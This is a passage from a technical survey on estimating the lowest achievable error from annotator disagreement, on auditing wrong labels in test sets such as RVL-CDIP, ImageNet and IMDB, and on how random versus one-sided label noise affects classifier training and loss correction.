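In practice, nobody knows p(y | x), but the share of annotators who chose each label can stand in for it. For two categories, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the lowest possible error rate by taking the smaller of the two shares for each text and averaging them. This requires neither a trained model nor the texts, so a hospital could estimate the limit for a diagnosis without releasing patient records.

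The estimate is right on average when the probabilities are exact, but too low when there are few annotators. For the quoted slur, the true unavoidable error is 0.40. Three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and will split two to one 72% of the time, which gives 1/3. The average estimate is therefore 0.24. It rises to 0.30 with five annotators and 0.395 with 50. With a single annotator the estimate is always 0, because disagreement requires at least two labels.

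The error arises because the method uses the votes themselves to decide which share is the smaller one. If most people would call a text "hateful" but two of its three annotators happen to choose "not hateful", the method takes the "hateful" share as the minority. Ishida and colleagues prove that knowing which category is truly more likely would remove the bias, because the method could then always average the shares of the less likely category. Builders rarely know this for disputed texts, where it matters.

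Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too high on average. Its downward bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear texts, where m is the number of annotators per text, but only in proportion to 1/√m for texts near an even split. This fits the example above. On a post that 95% of people would call hateful, three annotators already give an average estimate of 0.048, close to the true 0.05.

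They also give a much tighter limit on the size of the bias. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the earlier formula allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error with two categories cannot exceed 0.5. The new limit is 0.00276. But the example assumes that the true error is at most 0.0005, so an estimate that is never negative could not be too low by more than 0.0005 even without the new limit. The direction of the bias and its dependence on how disputed the texts are seem more useful to builders than this figure.

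More annotators will not improve the estimate of the limit if they label under different conditions from the people who made the gold labels. Ishida and colleagues discovered this when an image classifier appeared to beat the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The creators of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for terms such as "frog", shrunk the results and asked people to remove wrong ones. The soft labels came from about 50 other people per picture, who named the object from the shrunken version alone. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more, and the estimated Bayes error was too high for the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from the second group, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

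Ushio and colleagues propose correcting such mismatched soft labels with isotonic calibration. The method needs one label per text from the right process, and it assumes that the soft labels at least rank the texts correctly, from least to most likely to be positive. It sorts the texts in that order and then finds the probabilities that best fit the labels from the right process without decreasing along the ranking. If annotators are too hesitant about every post but still rank the posts correctly, the method can recover the right probabilities given enough texts.

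Soft labels can be calibrated and still give the wrong Bayes error. Suppose half of all posts are hateful and everyone can tell which ones. Soft labels that give each post a 50% chance of being hateful are perfectly calibrated, since half of the posts are hateful, but they imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

To check their method on real data, Ushio and colleagues used a test devised by Renggli and colleagues. The tester replaces a known share of the labels with random ones, which raises the Bayes error by a predictable amount, and then checks whether the estimates rise accordingly. On three collections of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, the isotonic estimates fell outside the possible range by less than 0.003 on average. Estimates from beta calibration, another common technique, fell outside it by 0.054 on one of the collections, so the choice of method matters.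 The theory so far covers only tasks with two categories.

### Fano's inequality

Another route to the limit goes through entropy, which measures how spread out a soft label is: H = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when annotators split evenly between two categories. Fano's inequality, a classic result of information theory, connects the entropy of a text to the chance e that a classifier gets it wrong:

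H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. When H on the left is high, e must also be high, so the inequality sets a minimum error for any classifier.

This minimum is never higher than the exact Bayes error, and it can be far lower, because texts with the same entropy can have very different largest probabilities. For example, suppose annotators choose among seven emotions. On one comment, they split evenly between anger and sadness. On another, 85% choose joy and the rest spread evenly over the other six emotions. Both soft labels have an entropy of about 1 bit. The exact minimum error is 50% for the first comment and 15% for the second, but Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only 15% for both because it uses only the entropy. Fano's minimum is exact when the votes for the other categories are spread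 evenly, as on the second comment, so it is always exact with two categories.

If the probabilities are known, there is no reason to prefer Fano's inequality for estimating the highest accuracy. It remains useful as a cross-check because it uses the entropy rather than the largest probability, and because that entropy is also the lowest possible cross-entropy when models are scored against soft labels.

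### The error floor for GoEmotions

Inoshita's *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* applies these ideas to GoEmotions, which has almost 58,000 comments but only about 3.4 annotators per comment. The original 27 emotions and "neutral" are too many to estimate from so few votes, so the main analysis merges them into seven categories, and then into four.

Inoshita compares three estimators. The simplest uses the raw vote shares and is too low, for the reason given above. The second, named NSB after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, corrects for small samples and tends to be too high. The third adjusts the shares for each comment using voting patterns that are common across the whole dataset, such as frequent confusion between two emotions. With seven categories, the estimated Bayes error ranges from 0.258 with raw shares to 0.391 with NSB, and with four categories,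 from 0.227 to 0.328.

The range matters because a publicly available RoBERTa classifier has an error of 0.388 on the seven categories. The classifier could still improve considerably if the floor is 0.258, but not at all if it is 0.391. Inoshita estimates that the irreducible share of the classifier's error is between 0.38 and 1.03, depending on the method. A share above 1 is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimated floor is too high or the comparison is otherwise faulty.

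The lowest value is deliberately cautious. Inoshita estimates the floor from roughly half of each comment's annotators and scores the classifier against the others, so that no vote is used twice. The method uses raw vote shares, which underestimate the floor when there are so few votes, and removes the disagreement that a statistical model attributes to careless labelling. The resulting floor is 0.150, or 39% of the classifier's error, and changing the settings lowers that share to 34%. Inoshita accepts only claims that hold under the most cautious estimate, which leaves only the claim that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

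The true share is probably higher. Inoshita simulated seven-category data with a known Bayes error of 0.261 and three annotators per comment. Raw shares underestimated this error by 0.072 on average, NSB overestimated it by 0.064, and the third estimator was off by only 0.001. On GoEmotions, the third estimator gives a floor of 0.379 and an irreducible share of 0.99, which would leave the classifier almost no room to improve. But this estimator may be less accurate on real comments, because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes.

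Whether careless labels should count as irreducible error also depends on the decision being made. No model can predict slips such as a click on the wrong button, so they are irreducible for someone deciding whether to buy a larger model, but paying for better labels could remove them. Without the correction for carelessness, about 52% of the classifier's error is irreducible even when calculated from raw shares. That figure did not pass Inoshita's own test, but it seems closer to what the buyer of a larger model needs to know.

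Tests of other models did not show whether the error was near the floor. ModernBERT-large, a bigger encoder, had an error of 0.386, within the range of 0.382 to 0.419 for the three smaller ones. The encoders could have similar errors because they are near the floor, or because all four learned the same flaws from the same kind of training labels. GPT-4o-mini, with eight examples in its prompt, did much worse, with an error of 0.526. It is a small, old model and was the only LLM tested, so its result is weak evidence about current LLMs.

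Estimates for other subjective tasks vary in the same way. Inoshita puts the Bayes error between 0.173 and 0.212 for a collection of texts each labelled as offensive or not by five annotators, and between 0.206 and 0.261 for one labelled for irony. The correction for carelessness reduces the lower estimates to 0.137 for offensiveness and 0.139 for irony. Much of the apparent extra difficulty of irony may therefore come from less careful annotation.

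A rare category can have a low floor even if it is hard to detect. When Inoshita treats each of the original emotions as its own yes-or-no question, the floor is 0.218 for "neutral" and only 0.003 for grief. Annotators apply the label "grief" only about 0.3% of the time, so a classifier that never predicts grief would already have an error of about 0.003. The Bayes error, like accuracy, is therefore a poor guide to rare categories, and the best possible F1 is much harder to calculate because it does not break down into separate errors for each text.

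### Why the limit depends on who labels and how

*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2025) estimates that contradictory annotations limit models to a score between 62.6 and 67.5 on LVIS, a dataset for finding objects in images. The best models were already at the upper end of that range, and the paper concludes that "model capacity is sufficient to solve current object detection problems". It seems safer to conclude only that LVIS can hardly show further progress with its present labels, since better labels might still reveal differences between the models.

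The distribution p(y | x) describes how a group of annotators labels a text, rather than a fixed property of the text. Inoshita defines it for a particular population of annotators, a codebook, a taxonomy, and the context that annotators see, so changing any of these can change the limit on accuracy.

The Bayes error depends partly on who the annotators are. Suppose a platform draws its annotators equally from two communities, and everyone in the first calls a certain post hateful while nobody in the second does. The Bayes error on this post is 50%, but it would be zero if all the annotators came from the same community, or if the classifier's input included each annotator's community. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* suggests that when annotators differ in such stable ways, builders may do better to predict each annotator's labels than to merge them.

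A post such as "He actually said this" is easier to judge with the rest of the conversation, so annotators who can see the thread may disagree less. A classifier that reads the thread can also have a lower error rate than the Bayes error calculated for the post alone, because that limit applies only to classifiers with the same input. If only the annotators see the thread, the classifier lacks information they used, like the simulated models from which Richie and colleagues withheld a feature, and its accuracy may fall below human agreement.

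The codebook can greatly affect how well annotators agree. In one of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, three annotators decided whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their alpha was only about 0.27, so they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Several LLMs also reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the annotators, though two of the smaller LLMs got worse. The improvement may be partly due to familiarity, since the annotators had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. Even so, an accuracy limit calculated from the first labels would have made the task look far less predictable than it later proved.

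A clearer rule is not necessarily better, however. Nakamura and colleagues warn that telling annotators to put every unclear case in the same category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. The Bayes error would fall, but the classifier would learn an arbitrary rule.

Merging categories can also lower the limit on error and can never raise it. If the four posts in the table had only the labels "objectionable" and "normal", the disagreement over the threat would disappear, as would most of the disagreement over the insult, and the Bayes error would fall from 23.75% to 8.75%. On HateXplain, where many disputed posts had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", merging those two categories would presumably have a similar effect. But a platform that removes hate speech and only hides offensive posts needs to distinguish the two, which a classifier with merged categories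 could not do, despite its higher accuracy.

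## How many test labels are wrong, and what changes when they are corrected?

When a gold label is wrong, a classifier loses a point for the correct answer and gains one for repeating the annotator's mistake. The effect on its score depends on how many labels are wrong and how often it repeats the mistakes. Unlike disagreements between careful annotators, these mistakes can be corrected, and several teams have rechecked well-known test sets to see how common they are and whether correcting them changes which model scores best.

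### Wrong labels and measured accuracy

Suppose a classifier with true accuracy a sorts texts into two categories, a share e of the gold labels is wrong, and the classifier is equally accurate on texts with right and wrong labels. It scores a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong, because with two categories there is only one wrong answer to give. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

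If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. Measured accuracy is e + a(1 − 2e), where e is the share of wrong labels and a is the classifier's true accuracy, so the gap between two classifiers shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. A true lead of two points becomes 1.8 points when 5% of the labels are wrong and 1.2 points when 20% are. With 20% wrong, a tester needs nearly three times as many texts to detect the lead as with correct labels. The better classifier still scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

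Label errors can lower F1 on a rare category much more than they lower accuracy. Take 1,000 posts, 150 of them hateful, and suppose that 5% of the labels in each category are wrong. About 8 hateful posts lose the "hateful" label and about 43 harmless ones gain it. Against these labels, a perfect classifier scores 95% on accuracy but only 0.85 on F1 for "hateful", mostly because it appears to miss the 43 harmless posts labeled hateful.

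### Classifiers that repeat the mistakes

The formula no longer holds if a classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes from its training labels. Let c be its accuracy on correctly labelled texts, and r the share of wrongly labelled texts on which it gives the same wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = c(1 − e) + r × e

Suppose again that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that two classifiers are both right on 98% of the correctly labelled texts. The first repeats 80% of the wrong labels and scores 97.1%, although its true accuracy is 94.1%. The second repeats only 10% of them and scores 93.6%, although its true accuracy is 97.6%. The less accurate classifier therefore gets the higher score, and that score can exceed 95% even though only 95% of the labels are correct. The 95% cap applies only to a classifier that is always right. Measured and true accuracy can never differ by more than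 e, because correcting the labels changes the result on at most that share of the texts.

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students spent about two years checking every label, and the project lead reviewed each one that they rejected or were unsure about. They found about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, including 1.5% on pages that fit more than one category. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, although only about 89.5% of the labels are correct. A model can score above the share of correct labels if it reproduces the errors. A perfect model would be right more often than the gold labels, contrary to Larson and Leach's argument that no model can be.

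The reviewers found a better category for 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages. On these pages, LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, gave the original wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. A simple linear classifier based on word frequencies gave the wrong label 56.8% of the time and the corrected one 34.6%. The team then corrected these labels and removed 3,553 pages that had no clear single category. LayoutLMv3's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, while that of a linear classifier that also used image features rose from 93.1% to 94.8%. The linear classifier's 0.2-point lead means little, especially as it was trained only once, but it had trailed by 1.7 points before these changes. Ten models that had not been trained on RVL-CDIP's labels gained between 2.9 and 6.4 points.

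Models can predict mistaken labels in RVL-CDIP partly because of the identification numbers that the parties to the lawsuits stamped on the pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label, whether or not it is right. When Larson and Leach erased the numbers from the test pages, BERT, RoBERTa and two LayoutLM models lost 7.8 to 8.6 points on the pages without a clear category, but 0.8 to 1.4 points on the rest.

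RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its categories, so the reviewers had to write their own. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements about where a category ends. The reviewers rejected 31% of the "letter" labels. Of the letters they relabelled, 84% became memos, and in their criteria they describe the boundary between letters and memos as "frequently unclear".

### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

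Few teams can spend two years checking labels by hand, so most use a model to choose which ones to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a well-known method. The invented example below applies it to 1,000 posts, 150 labelled "hateful" and 850 labelled "not hateful".

1. Split the posts into four parts, train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the fourth. Repeat this until every post has probabilities from a classifier that has not seen its label.
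2. Set a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives it among posts with that label. Say this is 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.9 for "not hateful".
3. Count a post towards a category if its probability reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the category with the highest probability wins, and if it reaches none, leave the post out. Suppose 80 of the posts labelled "hateful" count as hateful and 20 as not hateful. Of those labelled "not hateful", 490 count as not hateful and 10 as hateful.
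4. Scale the counts up to the number of posts with each label. The 80 and 20 become 120 and 30, and the 490 and 10 become 833 and 17. This gives an estimated joint table of given and correct labels, with 30 + 17 = 47 wrong labels, or 4.7%.
5. Flag the 47 posts whose given label has the lowest probability compared with the best alternative, and ask people to check them.

Each category has its own threshold because the classifier may be surer of some categories than others. If a post is labeled "hateful" but the classifier gives "not hateful" a probability of 0.8, step 3 does not count the label as an error, because 0.8 is below the average of 0.9 for "not hateful".

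Confident learning assumes that the noise is class-conditional, meaning that it depends on the true class and not on the text. It also needs most labels to be right, because its probabilities come from a classifier trained on the same labels it is checking. If annotators consistently label a certain kind of memo as "letter", the classifier will learn to do the same and the method will not flag the errors. Larson and Leach give this as their reason for checking RVL-CDIP by hand. The method also sometimes flags a correct label because the example is unusual.

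Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, tested four methods of detecting wrong labels by adding errors to existing datasets, and confident learning came last overall. With errors spread evenly over the categories, its average F1 was 58% on IMDB film reviews and 59% on tweets labelled for hate speech. The best method, which compares each text's label with those of the most similar texts, scored about 78% on both. Errors that depended on the text or its category were harder to detect than evenly spread ones. The ranking might differ elsewhere, because artificial errors may be unlike real ones and the researchers did not tune the methods extensively.

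Step 1 matters because a model gives high probability to wrong labels it has already fitted, so they no longer stand out. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tries to detect errors without holding out any data. Its best method for scoring how suspicious a label is had an average AUC of 0.72 on text, and the others had 0.53 to 0.58. AUC is the chance that a wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

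### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item that was checked and said whether it fitted the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. These are the results for the three text datasets, as shares of all labels.

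| Dataset | Flagged | Counted as errors | Majority chose the model's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum topics) | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

The Amazon figures after the first column are estimates from 1,000 flagged reviews. Error rates for the six image datasets ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles. The rate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 5.8%.

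For most of the errors in the text datasets, the workers did not agree on another label. On IMDB, they reached no majority on 552 of the 725 errors. The labels in all three datasets came from the writers of the texts, who had given a star rating or chosen a forum. A negative-sounding review with eight stars out of ten has the correct label under IMDB's own rule, though readers may be unable to tell. Many of these "errors" may therefore be texts that do not contain enough information to determine the label, a problem that relabelling cannot fix.

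The difference matters for judging current models. The best LLM in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison scored 96.5% on IMDB (in macro F1, which is close to accuracy on a balanced test set). If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the formula gives a true accuracy of 99.3% when 2.9% of the labels are wrong and 97.1% when only 0.7% are. Most of the remaining error could come from the labels or from the model, depending on what counts as a wrong label.

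The audit probably also missed many errors. When experts reviewed a sample from ImageNet, they judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, but also 16% of the unflagged ones. There were about nine times as many unflagged images, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate near 20% instead of 6%.

They tested how correcting labels affects model rankings only on image datasets. The rankings on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets did not change. On the 1,428 ImageNet images that received a new label, however, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet-large, the best of 34 models on the old labels, fell to 29th on the new ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers then removed correctly labelled images to raise the share of errors, and estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if about 9% of the labels were correctable errors.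 The share in the actual test set is 2.9%.

This suggests that larger models reproduce more of the label errors, but the comparison may favour ResNet-18. The images to check and the suggested new labels came from a ResNet-50 model, so models that resemble it may have an advantage. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open whether the larger models learned the errors in training or their developers tuned them too closely to the old test labels.

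### LLMs as auditors

LLMs can look for label errors without being trained on the labels being checked. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this on four datasets labelled for whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave 160 examples from each dataset to four LLMs, with four prompts per model, and averaged the probabilities. Where the LLMs' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label.

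| Dataset | Task | LLMs disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The range from 6% to 21% is the share of all labels that the researchers found to be wrong, although a caption in the paper describes it as the share of label errors that LLMs detect. The share of errors the LLMs caught is unknown because nobody rechecked the labels they agreed with. The LLMs' confidence was a useful guide to which disagreements to check. When it exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

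Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, an encoder fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%, and its AUC rank fell from second to eighth of nine models. It had probably learned some of the same labeling mistakes that were in the original test set.

However, the procedure also favours the LLMs. A label could change only if the LLMs had disputed it, so every correction turned one of their apparent errors into a correct answer. Any mistakes they shared with the original annotators remained and were still scored as correct. Across the four datasets, the LLMs' combined answers matched about 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. The two researchers also agreed only moderately before discussing their answers (a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.85 afterwards), so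 some corrections may be matters of judgement. The finding that many original labels were wrong seems fairly secure, but the ten-point gains are probably somewhat too large.

Checking labels that nobody disputed would help to settle this. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), an LLM labelled conversations between software developers and a second system flagged its likely errors. Reviewers also read 5,000 unflagged conversations and found only 11 wrong labels. But on ImageNet, 16% of unflagged labels were wrong, so it is unsafe to assume that labels a detector doesn't flag are correct.

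### What recent audits of text datasets found

An audit can greatly overstate the error rate if it only examines texts that a model got wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels in HateXplain. Two researchers reviewed these cases and considered 335 of the labels problematic, which is 56% of those reviewed and 17% of the test sample. The classifier's accuracy would rise from 69% to 86% if it was right in all 335 cases, but a problematic label does not mean that the classifier's answer was correct. Many of the cases concerned the boundary between hate speech and offensive language, on which HateXplain's annotators often disagreed. The 56% also cannot apply to the labels the classifier agreed with, since labels that a model disagrees with tend to be wrong more often, as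 *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds for image benchmarks.

Random samples avoid this bias, but small ones give very uncertain estimates. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in comments on German newspaper sites, four annotators relabelled 91 test comments. Each changed between 16 and 26 labels, but all four rejected the original label in only five cases. From these five, the study projects 78 to 96 wrong labels in the test set of 1,592, apparently a central estimate of 87 plus or minus 10%. A standard 95% confidence interval for five in 91 is much wider, at about 2% to 12%, or roughly 30 to 200 labels. The annotators also said that between 18 and 45 of the comments lacked enough context, so even a larger sample would not settle every label.

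Estimating an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes a random sample of about 460 texts. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested sampling methods on a collection of news text in which each word has a label such as person or place. A corrected version already existed, and 1.2% of its labels differed from the originals. Two of the methods reached their target precision after a median of fewer than 300 checks, out of about 301,000 words. Estimating how many labels are wrong can therefore take fairly little work, but finding and fixing all of them takes far more.

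The error rate alone is not enough to tell whether correcting the labels would change the ranking of models, because that depends on which models repeat the mistakes. Outside classification, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting a test in which systems turn questions into database queries substantially changed their ranking.

### A case where labels are not the limit

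*TamilEOT* estimates that 97.1% of the test labels in its dataset of telephone speech are correct, so better labels would make little difference there. The figure is 99.3% for the 62.3% of clips where two sources of evidence about the label agreed, and 93.5% for the rest.

If the best model's errors are independent of the 2.9% of labels that are wrong, the formula gives a true accuracy of 88.4%, compared with its measured score of 86.13%. Without that assumption, the true accuracy is between 83.2% and 89.0%, so the model is wrong on at least 11% of the clips. The estimate of label quality is rough, but only a large error in it would change this conclusion. A larger encoder raised accuracy by 2.9 points, more than the differences of up to 0.9 points between identical training runs.

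Earlier in the same project, the labels came from automatic rules, which treated a pause in the middle of a transcript segment as a sign that the speaker had not finished. The listener who checked 197 of the clips agreed with only 44% of those "unfinished" labels and 70% of the checked labels overall, so a model whose answers always matched the listener's would have scored only 70% on those clips. An LLM that could process audio then relabelled the clips for $5.69. Its labels matched the listener's on 97.5% of the 197 clips, though that figure may be slightly too high because the developer had chosen this LLM from seven by testing them on the same clips.

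## What do wrong training labels do, and can more data make up for them?

Wrong labels in a training set can change what the classifier learns, while those in a test set distort its score. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, the network could learn despite random errors but tended to learn one-sided ones. More data helps random errors cancel out, but when errors are one-sided, it leads the classifier to reproduce them more precisely.

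### Why random errors wash out

Suppose a training set contains many posts that look alike to the classifier, and a share p of them is hateful. With symmetric noise at rate r, the share of these posts with the label "hateful" is

(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

If 80% of the posts are hateful and 20% of the labels in each category are wrong, 68% of the posts have the label "hateful". As long as the error rate is below one half, most posts are labelled "hateful" exactly when most are hateful. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the noisy labels would therefore make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels.

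However, noise makes the right category harder to detect. With correct labels, "hateful" has a lead of 30 percentage points over one half. The lead falls to 18 points with 20% noise and to 6 with 40%. In general, a noise rate of r multiplies the lead by 1 − 2r. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. Noise therefore multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2r)², which is 1.6 at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

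*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) traces this factor to work from 1988 and expresses it as an effective sample size. A set of 10,000 labels is worth about 3,600 correct ones if 20% are wrong, and only 400 if 40% are wrong. The factor comes from mathematical guarantees about the error rate, so it is only a rule of thumb for any particular dataset.

A classifier can tolerate more random noise when there are more categories, because the wrong labels are split among them. With K categories, the correct label remains the most common one until the noise rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four categories.

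This kind of noise can still cause problems for rare categories. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that it preserves the decision only when the threshold is one half. A platform that wants high recall might flag any post with at least a 30% chance of being hateful. With 20% noise, a post with a true chance of 30% appears to have a 38% chance. If the platform keeps its threshold at 30%, it will flag every post with a true chance above 17%. The threshold that gives the best F1 on a rare category is also usually below one half, so random errors can lower F1 even when they don't change accuracy.

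### Why one-sided errors do not

Now suppose annotators miss 30% of hateful posts and never flag a harmless one. If a share p of similar posts is hateful, a share 0.7p will be labeled hateful. That exceeds one half only if p is above 0.71, so the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.71.

Under normal conditions, 60% of annotators would call the quoted slur hateful. With the noisy labels, its probability of being labelled hateful is 0.42, which is below one half, so the classifier will call it harmless. A million more posts labelled in the same way would make the estimate of 0.42 more precise but would not move it closer to one half.

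The errors do the most harm in uncertain cases. An open threat with a true probability of 0.95 still has a noisy probability of 0.67, so the classifier will flag it. If every post were obviously hateful or obviously harmless, annotators could miss 30% of the hateful ones without changing any of the classifier's decisions, given enough data. But if they missed more than half of the hateful posts, the noisy probability would always stay below one half and the classifier would flag nothing.

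The order of the posts doesn't change, because 0.7p rises whenever p does. A platform that sends its 500 most suspicious posts to moderators would still send the same ones. Only the cut-off is wrong, and a builder who knows that annotators miss 30% of hateful posts can fix it by flagging every post with a noisy probability above 0.35 instead of 0.5.

### How loss correction works

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to use this knowledge in training. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the label in the training data. The paper replaces this loss with one whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

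Let ρ₊ be the chance that a hateful post receives the label "harmless", and ρ₋ the chance of the opposite mistake. L(hateful) and L(harmless) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. For a post labelled "hateful",

corrected loss = [(1 − ρ₋) × L(hateful) − ρ₊ × L(harmless)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For a post labelled "harmless", the two categories swap places. In our example, ρ₊ is 0.3 and ρ₋ is 0, so the loss on these posts does not change.

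Suppose the classifier gives a truly hateful post an 80% chance of being hateful. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the post is labelled "hateful" and 1.61 if it is labelled "harmless". The corrected loss is (0.22 − 0.3 × 1.61)/0.7 = −0.37 for "hateful" and remains 1.61 for "harmless". Of such posts, 70% are labelled "hateful" and 30% "harmless", so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.37) + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with correct labels.

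Their other method keeps the ordinary loss but weights each post's loss by its label. Here it would give posts labelled "hateful" a weight of 0.65 and those labelled "harmless" a weight of 0.35, because only the "harmless" labels can be wrong. This has the same effect as moving the cut-off to 0.35.

Neither method recovers the information lost to the noise. The first divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which magnifies the random variation in the losses, so the classifier still needs more data than it would with correct labels.

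Both methods also depend on the noise rates, which the proofs assume the builder knows. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead tuned the rates by trying several values. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that, without known noise rates, noisy labels alone are generally not enough to find the correct boundary.

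Suppose a builder knows that 15% of posts are hateful, and annotators have flagged 10.5%. The annotators may have missed 30% of the hateful posts and flagged no harmless ones. Or they may have missed 41% and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless posts, which gives about the same total. In a group of similar posts where 32% are labeled "hateful", the first explanation implies that 46% really are hateful, and the second implies 53%. Because one figure is below half and the other is above, the explanations call for opposite decisions, and more labels from the same annotators may not show which is right.

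Bakshi and Maity find a single exception. When the two categories are equally common, the correct cut-off is the share of all labels that are "hateful", whatever the noise rates. This seldom helps, because hate speech is far from half of all posts.

The builder can solve this problem by having experts carefully recheck a random sample of the posts. If the experts find 200 that are really hateful, the builder can estimate the share that annotators missed to within about six percentage points. If 15% of posts are hateful, finding 200 means rechecking around 1,300. That is a lot of work for a small project, but the number stays the same whether the training set has ten thousand labels or ten million.

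### When the error rate depends on the text

Loss correction assumes the same error rates for every text in a category. Suppose instead that 40% of hateful posts are sarcastic, and that annotators miss 60% of the sarcastic ones but only 10% of the rest. They still miss 30% overall, so a builder who knows only the average will set the cut-off at 0.35.

For sarcastic posts the noisy probability is 0.4p, which exceeds 0.35 only if p is above 0.88. For plain-spoken posts it is 0.9p, which exceeds 0.35 if p is above 0.39. So the "corrected" classifier misses most of the doubtful sarcastic posts and flags some plain-spoken ones that are more likely harmless than hateful. The right cut-offs would have been 0.20 for sarcastic posts and 0.45 for plain-spoken ones. The ranking is also wrong, because a sarcastic post with a 90% chance of being hateful ranks below a plain-spoken one with a 50% chance.

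A builder who suspects that sarcasm is often mislabeled can estimate a separate error rate for it, but this is much harder for kinds of text that nobody has thought of. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that without correct labels or strong assumptions, no method can avoid a worst-case error proportional to the average noise rate, however much data there is. They also prove that ordinary training, which treats the noisy labels as correct, does about as well in the worst case as any method can. A more elaborate method can do better on a particular dataset, but only if its assumptions fit that dataset.

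Some noise of this kind leaves the best classifier unchanged. Menon and colleagues show that this happens when the error rate depends on the text but is the same in both directions and always below 50%. Long, rambling posts might produce such errors if tired annotators end up guessing. Sarcastic posts don't meet the condition, because people miss hateful sarcasm much more often than they see hatred in harmless posts.

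### Experiments with random errors

The best-known evidence that neural networks can cope with wrong labels comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled pictures and added copies with random labels. A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels per correct one recognised 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

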